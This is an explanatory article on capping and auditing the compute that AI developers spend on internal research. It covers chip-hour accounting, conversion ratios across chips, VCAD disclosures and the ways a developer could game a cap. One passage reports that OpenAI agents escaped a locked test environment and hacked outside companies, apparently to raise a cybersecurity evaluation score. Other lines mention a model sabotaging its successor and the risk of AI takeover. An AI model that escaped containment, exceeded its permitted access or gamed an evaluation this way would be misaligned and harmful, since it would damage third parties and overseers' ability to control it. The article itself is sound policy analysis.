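# Accounting for and capping the compute that AI developers spend on internal AI research

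## What a compute budget for AI research limits, and why it is proposed

A compute budget for AI research is a limit on how much computing power an AI developer may use to make its own models more capable. Under these proposals, a developer, or the state that hosts it, declares how many hours the developer's AI chips were available and what they were used for, keeps the research share below a limit, and lets an outside party check the figures. The idea has gained supporters because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, using the same chips that developers use to answer customers' questions. No government has yet enforced such a budget, and most of the detailed designs date from 2025 and 2026.

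### Chips, training and inference

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Computing is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that is still the common reference, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in a number format common in training. Real jobs achieve less because the chip spends some time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a job achieves, so an H100 that averages 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second has a utilisation of about 40 percent.

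Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts text well or completes tasks. Inference runs the trained model to produce outputs. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model uses inference to attempt tasks and the training software adjusts the weights according to how the attempts went. A research agent, a model that writes code, launches experiments and reads the results with little human help, also runs on inference, even when it is working on the next training run.

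A chip processes a customer's request and a research agent's request in the same way, with the same model weights in memory. It may draft emails for paying customers in one hour and, when demand drops, run an agent that is debugging an experiment in the next. It can also do both at once, because serving software commonly batches requests from many users. Whether its work counts as research depends on who sent the request and where the output went, and a verifier has to learn that from records.

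### The basic sum

A chip-hour is one accelerator available or in use for one hour. Take an invented developer with a fleet worth one million H100-equivalents, which means that a conversion rule has turned each chip in a mixed fleet into a multiple of one H100. The developer reports every 14 days. It therefore has 1,000,000 × 24 × 14 = 336 million chip-hours available in each period, and every one of them has to appear somewhere in this sum:

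**chip-hours available = declared uses + idle time + unexplained remainder**

Idle time covers chips that are off, broken, waiting as spares or not yet in service. The unexplained remainder is the chip time that neither declared use nor idle time accounts for. If the developer declares 300 million chip-hours of use and 23.5 million of idle time, the remainder is 12.5 million, or 3.7 percent of the total. That is as much as 37,000 chips could supply by running for the whole fortnight. A remainder of that size may only reflect bad logging, but up to that much unrecorded research could have taken place on chips that the verifier knows about.

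A developer's declared uses can add up to its known compute even when the declaration is false. The known total leaves out any chips hidden from the verifier, and the declared uses may include research that the developer has labelled as customer serving. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore splits verification into confirming that the compute auditors can see was used as the developer declared and confirming that there is no other compute.

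### How developers divide their compute

For years the best evidence on how AI developers split compute between research and inference was spending data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs from press reports. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch takes to be all of the company's research compute. Anthropic's revenue was $4.5 billion, and a gross margin of 40 percent implies that inference cost about $2.7 billion. On those figures, research took around 60 percent of the compute bill. The inputs were the company's own late-year projections, and the price of a chip-hour varies by contract, so the split in chip-hours could differ.

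The same group had earlier estimated that research took a larger share of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, about $5 billion out of $7 billion. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and other research runs rather than to the final training runs of released models. The final run for GPT-4.5, one of the largest of its time, cost an estimated $400 million.

Developers have since begun to publish their own figures on how they allocate compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers compute allocation, the share of research that AI performs, and the oversight of AI agents. The company expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate on slowing down, and it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

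*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a worked example covering a developer's whole fleet. Its percentages are illustrative and don't describe any actual company. Applied to the invented developer, they give the following totals in chip-hours.

| Use | Share | Chip-hours in 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including training | 64% | 215.0 million |
| Customer serving | 19% | 63.8 million |
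| Customer serving whose outputs feed back into training | 2% | 6.7 million |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 13.4 million |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 13.4 million |
| Idle | 7% | 23.5 million |

The chips in the third row served customers, but their output also helped to build the next model. Dean and Larsen therefore add that row's 2 percent to capabilities research, for a total of 66 percent.

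### How much the research agents use

The inference that staff use through agents has grown faster than any other part of the research share. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gave the first detailed numbers. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates that outside programmers pay for access to the models. The November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the October median at $2,400 (also reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Fourfold growth in about two months fits the trend that Emberson found in the spending data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

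Converting $2,400 into chip-hours requires two numbers that OpenAI has not supplied. The first is the value, at list prices, of what one H100-equivalent produces in an hour. If the chip costs $2 an hour to run, that value is a little over $3 at a 40 percent margin and $10 at an 80 percent margin. At those values, the median researcher uses 240 to 800 chip-hours a day, equivalent to 10 to 33 chips running around the clock. The second number is headcount, for which 1,000 is a round assumption. OpenAI includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects in this group.

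Total use depends on the mean, so it can't be found by multiplying the median of $2,400 by 1,000. The median barely depends on how much the heaviest users use, yet they can account for most of the total. In August the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 a day, more than eleven times the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November use ran as high as $23,000 a day. The mean must be at least $1,200, which is what it would be if half the staff used nothing and the rest used exactly $2,400. If $23,000 is the top of the range, the mean can be at most about $12,700, which is what it would be if half used $2,400 and the other half $23,000.

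| Assumed mean per researcher per day | 14-day total at $10 per chip-hour | 14-day total at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 1.7 million (0.5% of the invented fleet) | 5.6 million (1.7%) |
| $2,400 (mean equal to median) | 3.4 million (1.0%) | 11.2 million (3.3%) |
| $12,700 | 17.8 million (5.3%) | 59.3 million (17.6%) |

The same published figure could therefore represent anywhere from half a percent to more than a sixth of the fleet. Doubling the headcount would double every entry, and two more monthly doublings would raise the middle row from 1–3 percent to about 4–13 percent.

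The dollar figure covers nearly all use of coding agents, but it excludes the experiments and training jobs that the agents start, as well as the inference that generates training data. A cap on only the compute that agents use while thinking and writing code would therefore limit a small part of research compute, whereas a cap on all capabilities research would cover two thirds of the fleet in the illustrative split above. Proposals that sound alike can differ by a factor of ten or more in how much compute they cover.

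### Why limits on training runs miss the agents

Early compute-based rules applied to individual training runs. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Both thresholds are based on the observation that the most capable models had needed the largest runs.

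Research agents stay under thresholds of that kind even when nobody is trying to evade them. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, a fifth of the hypothetical developer's chip-hours over two weeks. If agents run 10,000 experiments of 10,000 chip-hours each, the experiments take 100 million chip-hours in total, considerably more than the single large run, but each one is only about one seven-thousandth of the threshold. The agents' own inference doesn't count toward the threshold because it isn't a training run.

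Such experiments produce better algorithms and better data, which keep accumulating even when large runs are delayed. Lifland calls the accumulated stock a "software overhang". Once the next large run is approved, the developer applies all the stored improvements together and capabilities jump. Until then, a rival could steal the improvements. This is the main reason supporters of a research budget want to count experiments and agents as well as training runs.

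OpenAI has published some evidence that compute shifts to other uses when a rule restricts only part of it. On August 7, 2026, the company added security restrictions to its Astra model after preliminary signs that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. Those figures imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with substitution and that researchers described finding other uses for the chips. The data cover one week at one company, and the restrictions were meant to improve security, not to slow research. They are still the most direct measurement available of what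 happens to freed chips when nobody limits the total.

Supporters also point to how much of the research agents now do. Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, by an index that relies partly on Claude's own ratings, as The Rundown AI notes. The worry is that better models speed up the research that produces better models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance was the likely cause of most of the speed-up. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

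### From treaty verification to the 2026 proposals

During 2025 several research groups began working on how states that distrust each other could verify an agreement to restrict AI development, a harder problem than reporting thresholds. Their work, which is unfinished, widened what would be inspected from a single training run to everything a data centre does. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author disclaims expertise, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, while better tools would let the data centres resume operating.

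Political attention came in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, apparently to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week after the disclosure. Its signers included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

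The letter did not specify what to measure. Within about a week, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, offered one answer in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper sets out four options for US regulation, including required minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety research. In November, Lifland, writing for the group, defined pacing as any deliberate step that makes AI of a given capability arrive later than it otherwise would, and proposed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), regular reports of compute use that third parties audit. A week later, Dean and Larsen added a procedure and a cap on capabilities research.

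One argument for starting with compute is that every other restriction depends on accounting for it. For example, a rule might bar developers from using their newest model for research until it is some months old. Enforcing that rule means checking that no chip in the company is running the model for research, which requires an account of all the chips. A rule that agents must always run under monitoring requires the same account. A cap set as a share of compute also applies to every company alike, which the AI Futures Project counts as protection against a government that wants to punish a particular firm.

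### The case against limiting compute

Sceptics can object that efficiency gains would soon leave a fixed cap restraining very little. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If research agents became cheaper at that pace, 50 million chip-hours next year would support as much research as 650 million do now. Supporters can answer that part of the fall comes from research that a cap would slow. Roodman's figure also describes the price of using models, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of research progress. Even so, human researchers and companies outside the cap would continue to improve efficiency, so the limit would need regular revision.

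A second group would measure models instead of chips. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Such limits are attractive because they track something close to capability, however few chips a developer used. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and supported shared measures, but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science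 problems, so a developer could make a much better research agent without lowering its loss.

Compute also may not be the main limit on research. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In interviews summarised by The Rundown AI, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. If good ideas are the scarce input, a developer that loses half its research compute will drop its weakest experiments first and lose much less than half its progress. OpenAI describes compute as one "gating factor" among several, though one that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. If so, a cap would slow research less now than it would as automation proceeds.

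The AI Futures Project, one of the groups proposing a compute budget, concedes that capping research at a constant share of compute would gain most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is least useful. It also concedes that a well-run system of risk assessments would do better. For example, a company that catches a model sabotaging its successor needs to withdraw that model, and a smaller research budget does not force it to. The group also expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, since most projects will contain some of both.

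Even if the cap works, its expected benefit is limited. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog version of the November proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid AI-driven progress in AI) by a year. In their illustrative fleet, the cap would cut research compute by more than three quarters. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to put a more durable agreement in place. For a reader who doubts that governments would do this within a year, the estimate is a reason against cutting research compute this much.

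## Choosing a unit that works across different chips

The invented developer's fleet equals one million H100-equivalents only under a particular conversion rule. Real fleets are just as mixed. Anthropic runs its Claude models on over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million Google TPUs, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. To limit research across such a fleet, a regulator needs a unit for adding hours on one kind of chip to hours on another.

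No standard unit exists. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies follow shared rules for their financial accounts, but each large developer tracks compute with its own tools. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for a standard. The aims behind them also apply to the choice of unit, which should leave developers little room to game the count, should not discourage work that reduces risks, and should be one that different companies and jurisdictions can apply consistently.

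### The candidates

| Unit | What it measures | Who already records it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Time for which chips were available or in use | Companies' job schedulers, cloud providers' billing systems |
| FLOP performed | Arithmetic actually done | Developers, as estimates for large training runs |
| H100-equivalent hours | Chip-hours weighted by each chip's capacity | Epoch AI, as estimates from outside |
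| Total processing performance (TPP) | A chip's peak arithmetic rate, adjusted for number format | Chip makers, for US export licensing |
| Tokens generated | Text that models write, in pieces about as long as a short word | Serving software, to bill customers |
| Money | What the compute cost | Finance departments, cloud invoices |

Raw chip-hours are the easiest unit to check, since a verifier needs little more than a list of chips and the time each one ran. But an hour on Nvidia's GB200 counts the same as an hour on Amazon's Trainium2, even though the GB200 can do almost four times as much arithmetic in that time. A developer could exploit this by giving its fastest chips to research. Existing records don't always have enough detail to correct for chip speed. For example, the University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page reports 810,100 GPU-hours on one cluster in the year to date, but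 the cluster's scheduling software doesn't record which model of GPU each job used.

The EU's AI Act measures compute in FLOP performed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to estimate this. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak rate and utilisation, or it can work from the size of the model and the amount of data. For a standard language model, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, and generating text takes about two. A developer could understate its utilisation, which outsiders can't easily observe. It could also fill its chips with work that involves little arithmetic, and the inference that research agents run is often like this.

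The number of tokens depends heavily on how a developer runs its machines. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two test results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. The system produced about 48,900 tokens a second when it served 1,536 requests at once, but only 804 when it served five, although each of those five received text about five times as fast. A developer could therefore run small batches to get both faster agents and a lower token count. It could also lower the count by using a larger model that achieves more with each token. Experiments that train models may generate no tokens at all.

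Money has an advantage over the other units because financial auditors already check spending. But a developer could get more compute for the same money by buying it below the market price from a parent company or an investor, or by moving research to better-value chips. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) describes a test of agent workloads in which Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. A fixed dollar budget could therefore allow more than twice as much research inference on Trainium3 as on the GB300.

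### Total processing performance

The US government uses TPP to decide which chips need an export licence, and its 2025 rule on AI exports also set country allowances in TPP. The formula is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions a second. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 has a MacTOPS of about 494.7 for 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip works twice as fast on half as many bits. The main US licensing threshold is a TPP of 4,800.

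TPP describes a chip's performance, so a budget would have to multiply it by hours of use. Chipmakers have already calculated it under a legal definition, which makes it harder to dispute than a developer's own estimate. But it leaves out memory and the links between chips, so a developer could lower its declared total by running agents on chips with low arithmetic performance and fast memory. Nvidia designed one such chip, the H20, for sale to China under earlier export limits. Its TPP is about 15 percent of the H100's, but it reads its memory about 20 percent faster.

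### Converting a mixed fleet

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database converts a fleet to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate for dense 8-bit operations by the H100's. "Dense" excludes a shortcut that skips zeros, which can double the advertised rate. A rule has to specify dense rates because chipmakers' data sheets often give the doubled figure.

Suppose the invented developer owns 640,000 chips of four kinds. They equal exactly one million H100s in peak arithmetic speed, based on rounded figures from the makers' published specifications. The last column repeats the conversion using memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Each GB200 entry refers to one GPU, not the two-GPU module that Nvidia also calls GB200.

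| Chip | Number | Peak 8-bit rate (10¹⁵ FLOP a second) | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 140,000 | 2.0 | 140,000 | 3.35 | 140,000 |
| GB200 | 200,000 | 5.0 | 500,000 | 8.0 | 478,000 |
| TPUv7 | 100,000 | 4.6 | 230,000 | 7.4 | 221,000 |
| Trainium2 | 200,000 | 1.3 | 130,000 | 2.9 | 173,000 |
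| **Total** | **640,000** | | **1,000,000** | | **1,012,000** |

Measuring by bandwidth instead of arithmetic barely changes the total, but it raises the Trainium2 figure by a third, making those chips the third-largest group, ahead of the H100s. If the developer used all its Trainium2 chips only for research throughout the fortnight, it would declare 44 million H100-equivalent hours by arithmetic and 58 million by bandwidth.

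Per chip, these four rank in the same order by either measure, but other chips change places. The H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic, far less than a Trainium2, but 1.2 by bandwidth, more than an H100. The H200, which IFP, a Washington think tank, describes as essentially a memory-heavy H100, counts as 1.0 by arithmetic and 1.4 by bandwidth. Since January 2026, US policy on chip exports to China has used both measures. The government considers licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second.

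### Why memory can matter more than arithmetic

A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. If a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each is answering a single request on an H100, reading the 70 gigabytes takes about 21 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic, 140 billion FLOP, takes 0.07 milliseconds at the peak rate. The chip can therefore generate at most 48 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. An H200, which has the same arithmetic units but faster memory, could generate up to 69 tokens a second.

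Developers avoid most of this waste by serving many requests together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. In this example, reading and arithmetic would take equal time at about 300 simultaneous requests. But the chip also keeps a separate cache of intermediate results about each request's text so far, which no other request can use. Agents work through long files and histories, so their caches fill the chip's memory and limit how many requests it can serve at once.

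When reading a prompt, by contrast, the chip can process all the tokens together, as it does in training, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. So peak FLOP is a reasonable basis for weighting training, but it can badly misstate the capacity available to agents that generate a lot of text.

The same mechanism undermines a budget in FLOP performed. The H100 above, writing 48 tokens a second, performs about 7 × 10¹² FLOP a second, while training at 40 percent utilisation performs 4 × 10¹⁴. A FLOP budget would count an hour of training as about 60 times as much as an hour of writing on the same chip. Serving one request at a time is an extreme case, but the bias is in the same direction whenever memory limits the chip's speed. The bias could also work against safety if monitoring counted toward the limit. A model that monitors agents reads much more than it writes, so an hour of running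 it would use more of the budget than an hour of running the agent it watches.

Memory bandwidth alone doesn't capture the difference between chips either. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300, a newer version of the GB200, has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on the agent workloads in Li's model. Yet it has only 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit rate and 2.4 times its bandwidth. Part of the difference comes from how the chips are connected. GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity of chips with the same silicon in groups of eight.

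The ratio also depends on the model that the chips run. According to NVIDIA, GB300s achieve up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of H200s on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. These are a vendor's best cases, but memory limits may explain the gap between them. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 0.8 terabytes and fits in the 1.1 terabytes of memory in a server with eight H200s, while Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes and does not fit.

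A developer could exploit a mismatch this large without misreporting anything. Suppose it owned only 140,000 H100s and 200,000 GB300s. The H100s would make up 22 percent of the fleet's peak arithmetic but, by Li's index, less than 3 percent of its inference capacity. If a rule based on peak arithmetic required the developer to reserve a fifth of its compute for customers, the developer could give them the H100s and keep nearly all its inference capacity for running agents.

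Training raises a similar problem, because large runs need thousands of chips to exchange results quickly. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One country's total includes 300,000 of the newest chips, tightly connected in a few data centres. The other reached its total with many weaker chips. Counting in H100-equivalents makes the two look equal, but only the first is well placed for the largest training runs.

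### Number formats and specialised chips

Epoch AI has changed the number format it uses to calculate its chip ratios. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) compared chips at 16 bits to estimate companies' holdings, but the sales database now uses 8 bits. The choice makes little difference to the ratios between the four chips in the invented fleet, since each runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

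At 4 bits, the GB200 doubles its speed again, to about 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, while the H100 doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic. If a rule counted each chip at its fastest format, the 200,000 GB200s would count as a million H100s instead of half a million, and the fleet's total would rise from 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents with no new chips. A developer that did all its research on GB200s would want the 8-bit ratio, because it would halve the compute counted against its cap.

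TPP avoids this jump for the GB200, because halving the bit length cancels the doubled speed. It doesn't do so for the GB300, whose 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate. The US definition uses the format with the highest result, so a GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000 and counts as 3.8 H100s, rather than the 2.5 its 8-bit rate would give.

Some chips for inference don't fit either conversion. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* explains that Groq and Cerebras processors have their memory built into the chip itself. Trackers usually record the bandwidth of separate memory stacks, so a Cerebras processor would count as zero. If the rule used the processor's internal bandwidth instead, which Cerebras puts at 21,000 terabytes a second, one processor would count as more than 6,000 H100s. OpenAI already runs some of its inference on Cerebras hardware.

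OpenAI has also designed its own chip, as TechRadar reports in *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*. A developer that designs its own chips also writes the specifications that a conversion would rely on, so a verifier would need to test samples or get figures from the manufacturer.

### A fixed budget buys more each year

Sceptics of a cap object that efficiency gains loosen a fixed limit, and converting accurately between chips doesn't prevent this. Newer hardware is one source of those gains. Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a single year, while their 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. An average H100-equivalent hour, measured by arithmetic capacity, therefore delivered about 77 percent more agentic inference at the end of the year than at the start.

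Software can also increase the output of chips already in place. Nvidia improved its results on a standard benchmark 2.7-fold through software alone, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. Nexithon Technologies reports that the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius got 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour from one eight-GPU server by giving it a shared store for cached text. Without the store, 60 percent of the server's work on reading prompts was on text it had already processed.

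Better models account for much of the rest. Roodman found that cost fell 13-fold a year, while Epoch AI found annual falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. That range is too wide to provide a correction factor, and the falls reflect cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

It would be cleaner for the conversion ratios to reflect only how chips perform relative to one another on current software. Regulators could then lower the limit itself to offset gains that apply to every chip. If the ratios included those gains too, the H100-equivalent would lose its connection to physical chips, and verifiers could no longer compare a declaration with the number of chips a developer owns.

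### Publishing and revising the ratios

Under the VCAD procedure, Dean and Larsen would have developers log GPU-hours by chip type, convert them to a single unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios with each disclosure. Publishing the ratios would expose a developer that gave its research chips an unusually low weight. Outsiders would also need the hours for each chip type to recalculate the totals with other ratios. A developer that considers its mix of chips a trade secret could show those hours only to its auditor.

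Recording hours separately for each chip type also lets a verifier check that they add up before converting them to a common unit. The fleet's 200,000 Trainium2 chips have 67.2 million chip-hours in a fortnight, and the developer has to account for all of them. The verifier needs weights only to compare total research with the limit.

Regulators could then use peak arithmetic to weight training and a measured inference ratio to weight agents' work. Using two weights would be more accurate than using one, but it would give developers a new incentive to mislabel jobs. On a GB300, relabelling an hour of inference as training would cut its weight from 25 to 2.5. Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, so it would cause constant disputes over labelling. A single ratio for each chip would remove the incentive to mislabel, and it is probably the better choice until verifiers can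 tell training from inference.

Developers shouldn't set the ratios, since each gains from a low weight on the chips it uses for research. CSET wants the standards bodies NIST, ISO and IEEE to develop compute accounting with companies that already track their compute use. For the EU's training thresholds, Erben and colleagues suggest regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups monitoring developments between reviews. A similar division of work could apply to the ratios, with a standards body defining the tests and a regulator adopting the results.

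Reviews would have to come quickly after a chip's launch. Hart (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell Cuts AI Inference Costs 35x Per Token* that software updates cut the cost of a million tokens on Nvidia's Blackwell chips from 11 cents to 2 cents within two months. A ratio set on launch day could have been wrong by a factor of five within the quarter. A workable schedule would give each new chip a provisional ratio before its hours count, revise it after three months, and review the whole list once a year. Each change should take effect at the start of a reporting period, so a developer can't choose between old and new ratios after doing the work.

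Public benchmarks could supply much of the data, but participants often submit software built specially for the test, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, which describes a continuously updated alternative. Chip makers do this to make their chips look fast, while a developer under a research limit would want its research chips to look slow. The verifier should therefore run the tests itself or take results from someone with no stake in the limit.

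The H100 may not last as the reference unit. By January 2026 it accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and the largest new models no longer fit on a server with eight H100s. Li's index already uses the GB300 as its unit. If regulators also switched to it, they would have to convert past declarations and any limit stated in H100-equivalent hours at the same time, or the change of unit would itself loosen or tighten the limit.

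## Writing the declaration: what is counted and how each job is classed

In Dean and Larsen's VCAD procedure, the company prepares its declaration before an auditor checks anything. It logs every job that runs on its chips, adds up the hours and sorts them into categories, and publishes the result, for example every two weeks. Dean and Larsen wrote the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

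Developers can already produce a rough version of the declaration. Anthropic estimated that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research compute and AI-driven research about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A company that reports only occasional weeks could pick convenient ones. It can't do this if each fortnightly report starts where the last one stopped.

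### Which chips count

Dean and Larsen want the log to cover all the compute a company uses, whoever owns it. Suppose the invented developer owns 400,000 of the million H100-equivalents it uses, leases 350,000 in other companies' data centres and rents 250,000 from a cloud provider. A declaration limited to the chips it owns would cover 134 million of its 336 million chip-hours.

Some developers are also cloud providers, so no outside supplier invoices them for their compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI company shouldn't be able to escape the rules by treating its compute use as internal or by failing to list itself as a customer. The paper is about thresholds for large training runs, but a compute budget needs the same rule. Otherwise a developer with its own cloud business would declare less than a rival that rents the same number of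 chips.

A parent company should declare the compute of every subsidiary it controls. Joint ventures are harder to count. Company carbon accounts have the same problem, and their usual standard, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, lets a company count either its ownership share of a venture's emissions or all the emissions of ventures it controls. Neither method works well for research compute. If the developer owns half of a venture with 60,000 H100-equivalents but uses 80 percent of them, its ownership share is 10.1 million chip-hours a fortnight, while its actual use is 16.1 million. The missing 6 million would equal 1.8 percent of its fleet's total. Counting by use avoids this gap and gives the same answer however the partners rearrange their shares.

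A developer can also do research on other companies' chips, by paying to use a rival's model or hiring a contractor to generate training data. The seller logs those chip-hours as customer serving. The buyer doesn't know how many chip-hours the work took, but it can declare what it spent and how many tokens it received. Dean and Larsen count using outside compute among the attacks that worry them most, partly because a company can do it without lying outright. They want every report to state explicitly that the company isn't doing this. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data at all.

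If an agreement binds states, each state has to add up its developers' declarations, and it could easily count rented chips twice. If both the invented developer and its cloud provider declared the 250,000 rented chips, the national total would be 84 million chip-hours too high. To prevent this, the company that decides what runs on a chip could declare the use, while the provider declares only the chip and the customer's name. Heim and colleagues note that providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware, so the state could match the two lists. The state would also need a line for chips rented by companies too small to declare, and a rule for developers that use data centres abroad, because otherwise both countries might count those chips, or neither might.

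### What the log records

Each log entry lists the GPU-hours a job used, the chip type and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | User | Model | Data | Transcript | Feeds into training? | Links to other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Owner | – | Code and datasets | – | – | The agent that started it; jobs and agents it started |
| Customer serving | API key or login | Yes | Tokens | Yes, unless under zero data retention | Yes | – |
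| Internal inference | API key | Yes | Tokens | Yes, unless under zero data retention | Yes | Research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Yes | Tokens | Yes, unless the input is under zero data retention | – | Jobs it watches |

An API key is a code that identifies the account behind a request. Under zero data retention, the developer agrees not to keep the prompts and outputs.

The links matter because an agent's own inference can be a tiny part of the compute it controls. In Dean and Larsen's sample log, one internal user ran an unreleased model for 45 H100-hours. If that user were an agent that launched 20 experiments of 5,000 chip-hours each, the inference entry would still show 45 hours, but an auditor who followed its links would find another 100,000. Each experiment's entry also names the agent that started it, so deleting the link from one entry leaves a mismatch with the other.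 The links add no hours to the total, so no compute is counted twice.

Links between agents and the experiments they launch would also clarify figures such as the 12 percent that Anthropic reported for AI-driven research. Such a share could count only the agents' inference or also include those experiments, which may make it several times larger. With the links, a developer could publish both figures.

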